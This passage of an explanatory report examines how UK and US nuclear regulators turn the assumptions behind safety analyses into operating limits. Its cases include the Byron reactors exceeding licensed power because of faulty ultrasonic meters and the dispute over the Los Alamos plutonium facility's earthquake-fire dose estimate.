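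A large plant can have many rules, so ONR expects operators to grade them by importance. A rule matters more if breaching it could cause serious harm or would lead to harm directly, if it helps stop faults at an early stage, or if operators have a high degree of control over the condition. The most important rules should be together in one document if possible. ONR allows the others to appear only in operating instructions, as long as the safety case identifies them.

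Grading lets inspectors concentrate on the limits that prevent disasters, but they may carry out only limited checks on rules below the highest grade. ONR warns that lower-grade rules can be overlooked in the paperwork when a company builds a plant in phases. A limit on crane lifts or hours in a room could easily receive a low grade, because a single breach would rarely hurt anyone, and the assumption behind it could then stay wrong for years.

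### Checking that assumptions still hold

How often operators should check that a rule is being met depends on how quickly the condition can change. ONR suggests that a temperature or pressure might need an hourly recorded check as well as continuous observation, while checking the availability of equipment at each shift handover may be enough. In a waste store, years may pass between inspections, so the rules need large margins. ONR also wants people who did not make the records to evaluate them afterwards.

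In its draft principles, ONR accepts periods of temporarily higher risk, such as when workers must break into an old container to remove its contents, if the operator assesses and justifies them. It expects monitoring during these periods to confirm that the assumptions in the safety case remain valid. This might mean more frequent inspections or a risk monitor, a computer model that estimates the current risk from the actual state of the plant. The operator should also have a way to reverse the situation or regain control if conditions no longer match the safety case.

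A short duration is not enough to justify a higher risk. ONR tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator keeps extending the period of higher risk because the work is unfinished. An expected duration, such as six weeks, is also an assumed condition, and it often turns out to be wrong when a project runs late. ONR is also wary of "temporary" operating rules that have been in place for a long time.

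Some assumptions fail too slowly for daily checks to catch, such as when metal corrodes, suppliers stop making spare parts or the climate changes. Licence Condition 15 therefore requires periodic reviews of the safety case, and ONR expects one at least every ten years unless the operator robustly justifies a longer gap. In the draft principles, ONR asks operators to reconsider the original design assumptions, including how materials behave and how severe floods or storms might become. In October 2026, ONR listed the need for better periodic review at the Sizewell B power station among the concerns in its annual report on the industry, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

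### What goal-setting leaves to judgement

ONR sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them. It doesn't issue a standard list of operating rules. Following every rule isn't necessarily enough, because British law requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ONR therefore expects operators to do more than the rules require wherever that is reasonable.

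This flexibility is most useful where nobody can justify the usual assumptions. Trimble described old facilities at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, where the operator could not characterise the waste well. A feedstock rule is hard to write for unknown material, and waiting for perfect information would leave the waste in a deteriorating building. Trimble's answer was to begin with the least hazardous and best understood material, check that the equipment behaved as expected, and only then move on to the rest, so that early mistakes would happen with the least dangerous waste. The method relies heavily on well-briefed operators and close supervision, which inspectors would normally accept less readily than engineered protection.

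In the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, industry representatives said that it can be hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this sometimes leads to excessive caution. The government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* reports that an independent review led by John Fingleton found the nuclear system "overly complex" and said it favoured process over safe outcomes.

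ONR has responded by simplifying its guidance. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as restoring the safety case to "a practical tool" for managing risk. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a new policy also explains how inspectors use "relevant good practice" (established standards and methods), which the law does not prescribe. Shorter guidance should help operators see which assumptions matter, but it also leaves more for each inspector to decide.

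Inspectors also have discretion after a breach. ONR rejects the idea that it will normally prosecute whenever an operator breaks a rule. When an operator reports a breach, ONR considers how much harm could have followed, how far the operator lost control and was responsible for losing it, how long the breach went unnoticed, and whether it had happened before. Trimble adds the operator's track record and public expectations. This discretion should make operators more willing to report small breaches, which are often the earliest evidence that an assumption is wrong. But operators can't know in advance exactly how ONR will respond to a given breach.

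In 2016 ONR withdrew its approvals of individual operating rules at the operating reactors. It now approves overarching conditions for managing the rules, and operators routinely have to submit only the changes they classify most highly. ONR can still examine any other change, but if an operator classifies a change to an important assumption too low, ONR may not hear of it until an inspector checks the classification on site.

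## How do US power reactors turn assumed conditions into licence limits?

The main operating limits of a US power reactor, called technical specifications, are part of its licence. The company that runs the reactor (the licensee) can't change them without NRC approval, whereas UK operators can change many of their operating rules without asking first. Section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the technical specifications to be derived from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses its possible accidents.

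A value from the safety analysis can become a licence limit unchanged. In an example from NRC training material, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the licence limit is the same. Applicants must also summarise the reasons for most specifications. These "bases" accompany the specifications but are not part of them.

### Which conditions belong in the licence

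After 1969, licences came to include nearly every requirement for running a reactor, partly because nobody had clearly defined what belonged in them. Requests to amend the licences' technical specifications rose several-fold. The NRC concluded in the Federal Register (1995) that this had drawn attention away from the most important limits and harmed safety, though it couldn't quantify the harm.

The NRC set out four criteria in a 1993 policy statement and added them to section 50.36 in 1995. A reactor licence must now contain a "limiting condition for operation" for anything that meets any of the criteria, although holders of older licences may keep their original specifications.

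| Criterion | What needs a limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the reactor's coolant boundary | Leak detectors |
| 2 | Initial conditions of certain accident analyses | Coolant pressure and temperature |
| 3 | Equipment on the main path to a successful response to an accident | Emergency feed pumps |
| 4 | Equipment that experience or risk analysis shows to be significant for public safety | A standby system that shuts down the reactor by injecting liquid |

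The second criterion covers any "process variable, design feature, or operating restriction that is an initial condition" of an analysis of a design basis accident or transient in which a barrier against radioactive release fails or is threatened. A transient is a disturbance such as the sudden loss of a pump.

NRC reasons in the policy statement that operators should keep the plant within the initial conditions that the existing analyses assume (enclosed in Grimes, 1994, a letter from an NRC director to a member of the public). As long as they do, NRC presumes that the risk to the public is acceptably low. The licence obliges the licensee to maintain the conditions under which the analysis shows that the plant is safe.

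This applies even to conditions that nobody can read directly in the control room. One of the NRC's examples is the moderator temperature coefficient, which describes how the chain reaction responds when the cooling water warms up. Another is the hot channel factor, which compares the hottest part of the reactor core with the average. Engineers infer both from other measurements and calculations.

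The four criteria can still leave out some assumptions. The second applies only to design basis analysis, and the fourth only to equipment. An assumption about how often people do a task, such as the 50 crane lifts a year in the UK example, could therefore meet none of them even if a plant's risk estimate depended on it.

The NRC is more willing to use risk analysis to add limits than to remove them. A risk estimate can be enough to bring equipment under the fourth criterion. But a low risk estimate alone can't remove a limit that meets one of the first three criteria. Conventional accident analysis must also support the change.

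The four criteria still had their 1995 wording in July 2026. By then the Code of Federal Regulations also contained Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors. Part 53 requires the specifications to limit any inventory of radioactive material that could cause an excessive release in a design basis accident, which means the licence must explicitly cover this common initial condition. An executive order of May 2025 required NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due by November 2026, so the 1995 wording may change.

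### How one limit works

A typical specification has a limiting condition, a required action if the plant doesn't meet it, a completion time for that action, and a surveillance requirement for checking the condition. At Millstone, the condition was seawater at no more than 75°F, the action was to bring the reactor to hot standby, and the completion time was six hours. Staff checked the condition by reading the water temperature.

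A limit on equipment can have several stages. ONR's example of the four emergency feed pumps illustrates the system that UK power plants adopted from the US. The specification might allow operators to run with three pumps for perhaps 24 hours, during which they may also have to reduce power or check other systems more often. It might allow two pumps for a shorter period. If the operators can't restore enough pumps in time, they must carry out a controlled shutdown.

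Operators who take the required action on time are still complying with their licence, even though the plant doesn't meet the limiting condition. The safety case normally relies on all four pumps, and NRC explained in a letter to licensees that limiting conditions generally require all redundant equipment so that no single failure can defeat a safety system. With a pump out of service, the plant may lose that protection. But shutting down a reactor also carries risks, because it disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload. ONR describes the time limit as a balance between the risks of shutting down and those of running without the pump.

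A rough calculation shows what the time limit achieves. Suppose two of the four pumps are out of service. A fault that requires emergency feedwater happens once in ten years on average and disables one of the remaining pumps, and the last pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the specification allows eight hours in this state, the chance that the fault happens in that time and leaves no working pump is:

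*(8 ÷ 87,600) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000009*

That is about 1 in a million, where 87,600 is the number of hours in ten years. If the plant stayed in that state all year, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. The completion time therefore allows the assumption about four pumps to be false, but only for a limited time.

But the time limit applies to each occasion, and fifty such periods in a year would raise the chance to about 1 in 20,000. A separate NRC rule helps with this problem. Under an amendment that took effect in November 2000, licensees must assess and manage the added risk of maintenance before they do it, according to NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000).

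Section 50.36 also requires two kinds of limit for more serious problems. Safety limits protect the barriers against radioactive release. If a reactor exceeds one, the licensee must shut it down and can't restart it until NRC agrees. The second kind is the settings for automatic protection, which must be chosen so that the protection corrects the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. As with the canisters in the glovebox, the limits leave some margin between normal operation and the most extreme conditions the analysis supports.

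### Limits the licensee can change

The NRC's 1993 policy allowed licensees to move limits that met none of the criteria from the licence to documents they control. Limits outside the technical specifications are therefore easier to change, though each kind has its own procedure.

| Where the limit is | Typical content | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical specifications | Minimum number of emergency pumps | NRC, by amending the licence |
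| Core operating limits report | Limits that depend on the fuel now in the reactor | The licensee, using calculation methods that NRC has approved |
| Safety analysis report and associated manuals | Limits on less important equipment | The licensee, if the change passes the test in section 50.59 |
| Surveillance frequency programme | Time between tests | The licensee, under the programme's rules |

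The core operating limits report exists because a reactor gets some new fuel every year or two, and the limits on how power is spread through the core can change each time. Without the report, a licensee might need a licence amendment at every refuelling. The specifications list calculation methods that NRC has already approved, and the licensee uses them to calculate the new limits and sends NRC the report, but NRC doesn't have to approve each new limit.

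Section 50.59 lets a licensee change the plant or its procedures, as the safety analysis report describes them, if the change needs no new technical specification and passes eight tests. The licensee must request an amendment if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction (four tests);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
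- exceed or alter a design basis limit for a barrier against radioactive release; or
- depart from the calculation method that the report uses to establish the design bases or in the safety analyses.

Marvin Lewis, the Philadelphia resident Grimes was writing to, objected that moving limits to the safety analysis report would let licensees change them without giving the public a chance to intervene. Grimes replied that section 50.59 would identify the changes that needed NRC's approval and that NRC would inspect the controls on procedures. Three of the 29 commenters on an earlier version of the policy also opposed it, mainly because they feared the relocated limits would be harder to enforce.

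Lewis was right that the public loses something, because a change that passes the test needs no amendment and so no public notice. The arrangement seems reasonable for minor limits, since the old system obscured the important ones. But the licensee applies the test to its own proposal, so an error of judgement may go unnoticed until an inspector checks it.

Licensees have also gained more control over testing. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, more than 80% of operating US reactors have a programme that lets licensees decide how often to inspect certain equipment. NRC initially found that the Byron plant in Illinois had broken the rules by not reviewing changes to inspection frequency under section 50.59, but accepted in 2018 that this wasn't required. The institute, which represents the industry, says the original finding would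 have affected more than 270 changes across US plants. Less frequent testing can spare staff and equipment, but a pump failure may go unnoticed for longer.

### The 2% allowance for reactor power

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, and the amount depends on how much power the reactor was producing before. Analysts must therefore assume a starting power to work out whether emergency cooling could cope with a loss-of-coolant accident, such as a broken pipe.

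Most licensees have used a method that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, prescribed in 1974. The Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models* (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system) requires those licensees to assume that the reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power. The extra 2% allows for instrument error, because a reactor whose instruments read 100% might really be producing 102%.

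When NRC reconsidered this rule in the late 1990s, it couldn't find out why the Atomic Energy Commission had chosen 2%. The records of the original hearings contained no calculation of the measurement error. Staff had proposed an allowance for "instrumentation error", but the final rule referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the 2% might also cover something else. NRC couldn't tell when or why the wording had changed. It concluded from the history that the 2% was meant to cover only uncertainty in measuring power.

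For about 25 years, licensees had applied a 2% allowance for error in measuring reactor power without any recorded justification for that value. The value may still have been sensible. NRC thought 2% was a typical measurement error and estimated that a 1% change in power would alter the peak temperature of the fuel cladding by only about 15°F (8°C). Experiments suggested that other cautious assumptions in the method added hundreds of degrees to the calculated temperature. But without a recorded reason, nobody could easily tell which improvements in measurement would justify a smaller allowance.

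Operators calculate reactor power from a heat balance. In simplified form:

*power ≈ flow of feedwater × heat gained by each kilogram*

Feedwater is the water that the plant turns into steam. Most plants measured its flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe where the drop in pressure indicates the flow. Newer meters use ultrasound. The one at Comanche Peak in Texas times pulses of sound as they travel through the water. The NRC exempted Comanche Peak from the 2% allowance because of its better meter, then changed the rule in 2000 so that other licensees wouldn't need exemptions.

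Licensees may now assume less than 102%, though never less than 100%, if they show that the lower figure covers their measurement error. Take a reactor with a licensed power of 3,000 megawatts of heat. The old rule required an analysis at 3,060 megawatts. If a new meter reduces the error in measured power to 0.6%, the same analysis supports a licensed power of:

*3,060 ÷ 1.006 ≈ 3,042 megawatts*

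The licensee can ask NRC for another 42 megawatts, or 1.4%, without raising the power assumed in this analysis. NRC (2000) expected most increases to be around 1%. Each increase still needs a licence amendment, because licensed power is a limit in the specifications.

The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that better measurement would improve safety by making a reactor less likely to exceed the analysed power. The NRC did not fully accept this, because a licensee that uses the better meter to justify operating at higher power may slightly reduce the plant's overall safety margin. The NRC considered a small, controlled reduction acceptable.

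The institute also suggested that a plant with an error above 2% could offset it against other cautious assumptions in the method. NRC refused to let licensees adjust the method piece by piece. If the measurement error is larger than assumed in the analysis, licensees must bring the plant back within the analysis's assumptions, for example by reducing power.

The NRC did not require a technical specification for the flow meters. The licence would therefore limit reactor power directly, but the meters' accuracy would depend on the analysis and the licensee's own controls.

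### When the meters were wrong

A fouled venturi can give a false flow reading, which can cause a plant to produce less power than its licence allows. Exelon, which ran the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, used ultrasonic meters to correct the venturi readings and recover the lost megawatts, not to seek a higher licensed power under the 2000 rule. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), NRC had not specifically reviewed this use of the meters.

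The new meters read too low. If a meter understates the flow by 2%, calculated power is also about 2% too low. If operators then raise calculated power to 100%, the reactor will be running at about 102%, although in the control room it appears to be exactly at its limit.

Exelon became suspicious because Byron was producing more power than Braidwood, although their reactors were of the same design. The company compared the flow in the main feedwater pipe with the total flow in the four pipes that branch from it. In *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*, Kuczynski (2004) reported that the two differed by 1.572% at Byron Unit 1 in August 2003, more than the 0.70% the test allowed. Byron reduced power and stopped using the ultrasonic meters' corrections.

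Braidwood Unit 1 had passed the same test in May 2003, but Exelon later concluded that all four reactors had exceeded their licensed power. The test compared ultrasonic meters with one another, so it could miss an error they shared. Staff made a more independent check at Byron by measuring the flow with a radioactive tracer. The result showed that the old venturis had been accurate and that the meter on the main pipe was biased.

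Byron Unit 1 had run at up to 102.62% of its licensed power and Unit 2 at up to 101.88%. Unit 1 had exceeded even the 102% assumed in the standard accident analysis, before any allowance for other errors in measuring its power. According to Kuczynski, the units could have been exceeding their licensed power since May 2000, though NRC dates the meters' first use at Byron to June 1999.

Westinghouse, which made the reactors, and Exelon's fuel specialists repeated the safety evaluations at 102.62% plus 2% for measurement error. Every event they evaluated still met its acceptance criteria because the other margins were large enough, but Exelon established this only after the reactors had operated outside the assumption. NRC later rated the violation as having very low safety significance.

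Exelon first blamed noise in the ultrasonic signal, caused by pressure pulses in the water. After the tracer test, it called that explanation incomplete. It also criticised its staff for lacking a questioning attitude and for not using a diagnostic tool that could have revealed the noise.

The problem also affected reactors outside Illinois. By early 2004, 30 US reactors used this make of meter, and 13 of them had used it to justify more power under the 2000 rule. NRC had reviewed the error calculations for those 13. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Fort Calhoun in Nebraska received approval in January 2004 to go from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, but that Westinghouse then warned that the meter might not be accurate enough. The plant's owner asked for its old limit back before using the increase, and NRC agreed within a week.

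### When the limit itself is too weak

Even when a plant measures a condition correctly, unlike at Byron, it can be keeping to a limit that is too weak. Engineers might find an error in the old calculation behind the limit, for example, or introduce a new type of fuel that needs a stricter one. The industry calls a specification with such a limit "nonconservative".

Licensees that found a licence limit too lax often told operators to keep to a stricter value, and some did nothing more. NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (Administrative Letter 98-10, 1998) describes a plant whose licence set a minimum water level for its ultimate heat sink, the water that carries away the plant's heat. The licensee found that this level might not provide enough cooling for all the emergency equipment in an accident. It told operators to keep the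 water higher and drafted a request to amend the licence, but then postponed the request while it prepared for a planned shutdown. It never reported the problem, and NRC found out about a year later.

At another plant, a change in fuel design and earlier changes to a monitoring system meant that a licence limit might no longer prevent fuel damage if a control rod moved out of the core by mistake. The licensee added internal controls but took no further action until the NRC asked about them.

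In the letter, NRC accepted administrative controls as a short-term correction but expected licensees to request an amendment promptly. It warned that it might take enforcement action if they did not. In December 2020, NRC replaced the letter with Regulatory Guide 1.239. NRC's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020) announces the guide, which endorses instructions of the same name by the industry's trade body. Licensees don't have to follow the guide, but they must still comply with the regulations behind it.

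The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020) gives the example of a diesel generator whose fuel consumption was miscalculated. Suppose the licence requires 50,000 litres of fuel in the tank, but the corrected calculation shows that the generator needs 55,000 (the figures are invented). The licensee must first check whether the generator can do its job with the fuel it has. If it can't, operators must treat it as unavailable and take the action the licence requires, even though the tank meets the licensed figure.

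The licensee can then instruct staff to keep at least 55,000 litres in the tank, and must make sure they keep doing so. Some plants insert a coloured page into the specifications so that operators notice the difference. The licensee should also record the problem in its corrective action system, which NRC's resident inspectors follow closely, and check whether the tank fell below 55,000 litres in the past. A past shortage may require a formal report to NRC. The institute advises telling NRC's project manager for the plant about the faulty specification, even though it doesn't require a formal report on its own.

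Licensees can't use internal instructions to loosen a licence limit. If a corrected calculation showed that 45,000 litres would be enough, the plant would still have to keep 50,000 until NRC changed the licence.

The institute says the stricter instruction can't be the permanent solution, even if everyone follows it. The licence would still contain a figure that might not keep the plant safe, but section 50.36 requires a limiting condition to state the lowest performance needed for safe operation. The licensee could also withdraw its own instruction later, perhaps after the people who understood the reason for it had left. As the heat sink case showed, NRC may not know that the plant's safety depends on the instruction.

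The permanent solution is usually a licence amendment that changes the limit from 50,000 to 55,000 litres to match the safety analysis. The licensee may instead be able to revise the analysis so that 50,000 litres is enough, provided the revision passes the test in section 50.59.

There is no fixed deadline for correcting a faulty specification. The institute says that the time allowed should depend on how much the problem matters for safety, and that licensees should consider that following the licence may not keep the plant safe. If several plants share the same faulty specification, their owners may work with the NRC on a common correction, but each plant's licence remains deficient in the meantime. The institute warns that the common correction may change during development and no longer solve the problem at a particular plant, which may then need its own amendment.

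## When may an analysis start from a condition that only people maintain?

The US Department of Energy owns laboratories, waste stores and weapons plants and regulates their nuclear safety. At many of these sites the danger depends on what staff bring into a room, so the department needs rules on which conditions an analyst may assume. Its 2014 standard for facilities other than reactors generally forbids analysts to start from a condition that only people maintain. The main exception is a limit on the amount of radioactive material.

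### Two calculations of the same accident

The Department of Energy requires analysts to work through serious accidents twice. The first calculation, the unmitigated analysis, estimates the harm if the safety controls don't work. For a fire in a plutonium laboratory, the analyst assumes that the sprinklers fail, the ventilation filters catch nothing and nobody intervenes. The likelihood of the accident is then the likelihood of the fire starting. If human error could start it, the analyst should generally assume that it would happen more than once in 100 years, unless there is a good argument for a lower likelihood.

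The calculated dose determines what protection the facility needs. If a hypothetical person at the site boundary would receive more than 25 rem, the facility must have "safety class" controls, the highest grade. If the dose would be between 5 and 25 rem, analysts should consider such controls and explain their decision. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 a year. The calculated dose includes the radiation that inhaled material would deliver over the next 50 years.

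The second calculation, the mitigated analysis, repeats the first with the chosen controls working. It must show that these controls prevent the release or bring the dose below 25 rem. If an existing facility has no workable way to do this, its operator must list the accidents concerned, the controls it rejected and the improvements it plans.

### How much material escapes

The dose depends on the source term, which is the amount of breathable radioactive material that gets out. Analysts usually calculate it by multiplying five numbers:

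*source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor*

| Factor | Meaning | Default value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material at risk | The most radioactive material that the accident could act on | None; it depends on the facility |
| Damage ratio | The fraction of it that the accident really affects | 1 |
| Airborne release fraction | The fraction of affected material that gets into the air | Bounding value from a department handbook |
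| Respirable fraction | The fraction of airborne particles small enough to inhale | Bounding value from the same handbook |
| Leak path factor | The fraction of those particles that escapes from the building | 1 in the unmitigated analysis |

Suppose an invented fire affects 1,000 grams of plutonium powder. If 0.1% of the powder gets into the air, 30% of that is fine enough to breathe, and all of it leaks out, the source term is:

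*1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 grams*

If the walls and doors held back 95% of the airborne material, the leak path factor would be 0.05 and the source term 0.015 grams. Because these numbers are multiplied together, setting any one of them ten times too low makes the calculated dose ten times too low.

### What an analyst may take as given

An unmitigated analysis needs some starting assumptions about the building. Without them, the analyst would have to assume that all of the building's radioactive material is exposed to the accident at once. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 FAQs* (2026), a set of official answers about the standard, calls this a "parking lot scenario".

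The Department of Energy therefore allows initial conditions, but limits what they can be:

| Assumption | Can the unmitigated analysis start from it? |
| --- | --- |
| The building withstands the earthquake its designers planned for | Yes |
| A container survives a fall | Yes, if an assessment shows that it would |
| Sprinklers control the fire | No |
| Filters clean the air leaving the building | No |
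| An operator steps in to stop the accident | No |
| Staff keep combustible material below a limit | No |
| Staff keep radioactive material below a limit | Yes, if a specific administrative control protects the limit |

A specific administrative control is a rule or procedure that performs a safety function an important device would otherwise perform. The US Department of Energy created this class of controls after a 2002 recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that reviews safety at the department's defence sites.

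Analysts must document each initial condition and decide whether it needs a control to keep it true. The protection should match the importance of the assumption. A wall isn't safety equipment just because the analysis mentions it, but if the analyst assumes that the wall survives a fire and so prevents a serious release, the facility's technical safety requirements must protect it from alteration. If the operator later removes that protection, the analyst can no longer assume that the wall survives.

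Some permitted assumptions that seem purely physical also depend on people. For example, the Department of Energy lets analysts assume that material is present only inside a certified shipping container, but somebody has to put the material in the container and close the lid. The department also lets analysts assume that a facility only stores material, or that it never receives certain kinds of waste. Both assumptions depend on decisions that managers could reverse, so analysts have to consider whether each one needs a control.

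### Why a limit on combustibles can't come first

In a hypothetical plutonium building, a fire in one room would give a dose of 8 rem at the site boundary, and a fire throughout the building would give 80 rem. Staff have a rule that keeps paper, plastic and packaging to a minimum, so a fire would probably stay in one room. If the analyst could treat that rule as an initial condition, the unmitigated dose would be 8 rem, the building wouldn't need safety class sprinklers, and readers of the analysis wouldn't see the 80 rem figure.

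The Department of Energy forbids starting an analysis from a condition that only people maintain, because doing so would bypass the normal choice of controls. The department prefers equipment to administrative controls, passive equipment to active, and prevention to mitigation. An analyst who starts from a rule on combustibles has chosen an administrative control before anyone has asked whether sprinklers or a fire wall would be better.

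Analysts may dismiss an accident on physical grounds only if the argument doesn't depend on the facility's safety features or administrative controls. They can cite the building's concrete construction, but they can't avoid the ban by arguing that the large fire is impossible because staff never keep much paper there.

The ban may force analysts to study a fire much larger than any the building is likely to have, but it applies only to the first calculation. In the mitigated analysis, the operator can credit a limit on combustibles, and can even choose that limit over available equipment by giving a technical reason. The operator must first show how bad the fire would be without the limit, which seems a reasonable requirement for relying on people to maintain it.

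### Is the exception for radioactive material principled?

A limit on radioactive material can hide the need for equipment in the same way. Suppose the invented building holds 10 kilograms of plutonium, and its managers set a limit of 3 kilograms. The dose from the large fire falls from 80 rem to 24 rem. Safety class controls are then no longer mandatory, even though the lower dose depends entirely on staff following the limit.

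In the 2014 standard, the Department of Energy calls these limits "a special case" that analysts have "historically been allowed" to use, and adds that they define the initial conditions for the analysis. Neither point is a reason to treat a limit on plutonium more favorably than a limit on cardboard.

The Department of Energy gave a better reason in April 2026, when it ranked reducing the amount of hazardous material ahead of any equipment. A limit on plutonium therefore follows the department's order of preference, whereas a limit on combustibles would be put ahead of controls the department prefers. The department accepts that a limit on hazardous material may remove the need for other controls, because material that isn't present can't escape, even if the sprinklers fail.

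A small breach of the 3-kilogram limit also raises the dose only slightly, because dose in the formula is proportional to the material at risk. If staff exceed the limit by 10%, the dose rises from 24 rem to about 26. A small breach of a combustible limit could do far more damage if a few extra boxes let the fire spread to the next room. Sites also have to track plutonium for security, which makes a miscount easier to catch.

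The department's other explanation, that a limit on combustibles is "not inherent to the characteristics of the facility", is weaker because the same is true of a limit on plutonium. Staff can bring in too much of either. An analyst using the formula also doesn't have to use an administrative limit, and could instead use the physical capacity of the vault, just as one could use the sixty drums that the chemical store might hold regardless of the rule.

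The principle behind the exception shows only that holding less material is good, not that staff will keep to the limit. That assurance has to come from the specific administrative control. The department's own examples of these controls include rules that can fail, such as bans on certain packaging materials in waste drums, the kind of restriction at issue in the 2014 drum release in New Mexico.

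### Has the department revised the standard?

The 2014 edition was still in force in August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), an order approved that month, requires that edition for specified new facilities unless the approving official accepts an alternative. The recent changes are in the department's official answers, which first addressed administrative controls as initial conditions in 2026.

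The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that older facilities can keep using the 1994 edition, and many do. One is the plutonium facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where analysts and the Board have argued about starting assumptions since 2008.

### Los Alamos: from 2,000 rem to 23

The Los Alamos facility makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and power sources that run on heat from plutonium-238. In December 2008, its federal overseers approved the first major update to its safety analysis since 1996. One of the accidents analyzed was an earthquake that would set fire to the entire laboratory floor. Even with credit for safety controls, the estimated dose at the site boundary was more than 2,000 rem, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2012).

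The Board called for urgent action in 2009. Los Alamos strengthened the building, installed switches that cut the power in an earthquake, and put plutonium in fire-resistant containers and earthquake-resistant safes. When it redid the calculation in 2011, the dose was 23 rem, just under the guideline of 25.

Analysts had changed four inputs: the material at risk, the airborne release fractions, the respirable fractions and the leak path factor. The material at risk had fallen by nearly half, according to the laboratory's operating contractor. The leak path factor for the fire had fallen from 40% to 18%. Those two changes would reduce 2,000 rem to roughly:

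*2,000 × 0.5 × (18 ÷ 40) = 450 rem*

The remaining reduction, a factor of about 20, must have come mostly from the release and respirable fractions. So some of the improvement was physical, because the building held less plutonium, but much of it came from new assumptions about how plutonium behaves.

In June 2012 the Board told the department that the dose was actually above 100 rem. It reached this figure by correcting only the leak path factor and the respirable fraction of one material, and said other corrections would raise the dose further.

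### The 5% and 18% leak path factors

The Los Alamos analysts used records of fires after earthquakes in California and Alaska to argue that only a few rooms would burn. They modelled fires in those rooms on a computer, then fed the results into a second model of how air and dust would move through the building to estimate how much plutonium would escape. In the case that gave the 18% figure, two rooms burned while plutonium spilled in fourteen others.

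The analysts used 18% for plutonium released by fire but only 5% for plutonium released by spills. The Board's staff objected that the 18% came from a model of both together, so nothing justified a lower figure for the spills. Using 18% for both would multiply the spill's share of the dose by 3.6 and raise the total by about 80%. This implies that the spill contributed about 7 of the 23 rem. The corrected total is:

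*16 + (7 × 3.6) ≈ 41 rem*

That correction alone takes the dose well past the guideline.

The staff also disputed the respirable fraction, the share of airborne powder that can be breathed in, for finely ground plutonium-238. The analysts assumed 30% after a spill and 10% after a fire, although the particles average about 3.5 micrometres across and the department counts anything up to 10 micrometres as breathable. They cited tests on uranium to argue that fine powder clumps together. The staff replied that plutonium-238 heats itself and drives off moisture, so it should resist clumping. Los Alamos itself assumed a respirable fraction of 100% for a dropped container of the same powder.

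Using 100% for the earthquake as well would multiply the total dose by 3.3. Together, the two corrections give very roughly 137 rem (23 × 1.8 × 3.3), consistent with the Board's figure of more than 100 rem.

The head of the department's nuclear weapons agency replied in November and enclosed a technical response in which the contractor defended both leak path factors (D'Agostino 2012). The 5% had come from the 2008 analysis and lay within the new model's range of 1.5% to 17.6%. The contractor also pointed to pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. For example, the analysts had assumed that all the plutonium on the first floor would be exposed to both the spill and the fire, although they expected only four rooms to burn.

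The contractor added that using 8.6% for both releases would give much the same dose, and it does come to about 20 rem. But the 8.6% came from a model with the plutonium in its historical locations, so it depended on where staff had usually kept the material, and they might be free to keep it somewhere worse. The contractor accepted that using 18% for the spill would raise the approved dose, and formally declared a potential inadequacy in the safety analysis.

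### Gypsum walls and plastic shielding

The laboratory rooms had walls of gypsum board on metal frames. The analysis gave these walls no safety classification, and nobody had qualified them for the earthquake in question, but the computer models assumed they would stay up. Intact walls limit the oxygen that reaches a fire and the openings through which plutonium can escape, so the Board's staff thought the assumption might make the calculated dose too low.

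The contractor replied that a new calculation showed the walls between laboratories would survive. An engineer had judged that the corridor walls would also survive, and D'Agostino later reported calculations that supported this. The contractor also argued that if the walls between laboratories fell, less plutonium would escape, because some hot gas would flow into neighbouring rooms instead of the corridor. If so, those walls needed no special protection. But Los Alamos added the supporting references only after the Board had challenged an analysis that the department had already approved.

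The dispute over shielding was about how much material could burn. Some rooms contained acrylic plastic panels that protect workers from neutrons. The fire model included the fixed panels on only four gloveboxes, although one room had more than four, and it left out the movable panels.

The contractor disputed the Board's view of how the amount of plastic mattered. The modelled fire spread over four upright surfaces, which burn faster than flat ones, and the analysts had then increased its heat output by half. The contractor argued that it made no difference whether those surfaces were fixed or movable. This is a fair answer about the type of panel, but it doesn't explain why only four surfaces would burn in a room that contained more.

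D'Agostino called the analysis "reasonably conservative" but accepted that it needed improvement. The contractor said that even a higher dose would not lead to new safety class controls, because the laboratory had already chosen the important ones and planned others. Pessimistic assumptions can legitimately offset optimistic ones, as the UK operators' guide also says, but someone has to calculate whether they do. Los Alamos had a margin of only 2 rem, so it could not rely on judgement instead of a calculation.

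One of the planned controls was a ventilation system that could keep filtering the air after a severe earthquake. In March 2022 the department told the Board that its planned upgrades would no longer achieve this. The department would instead rely on the building itself to hold the plutonium in.

### Sprinklers and furniture in the 2024 analysis

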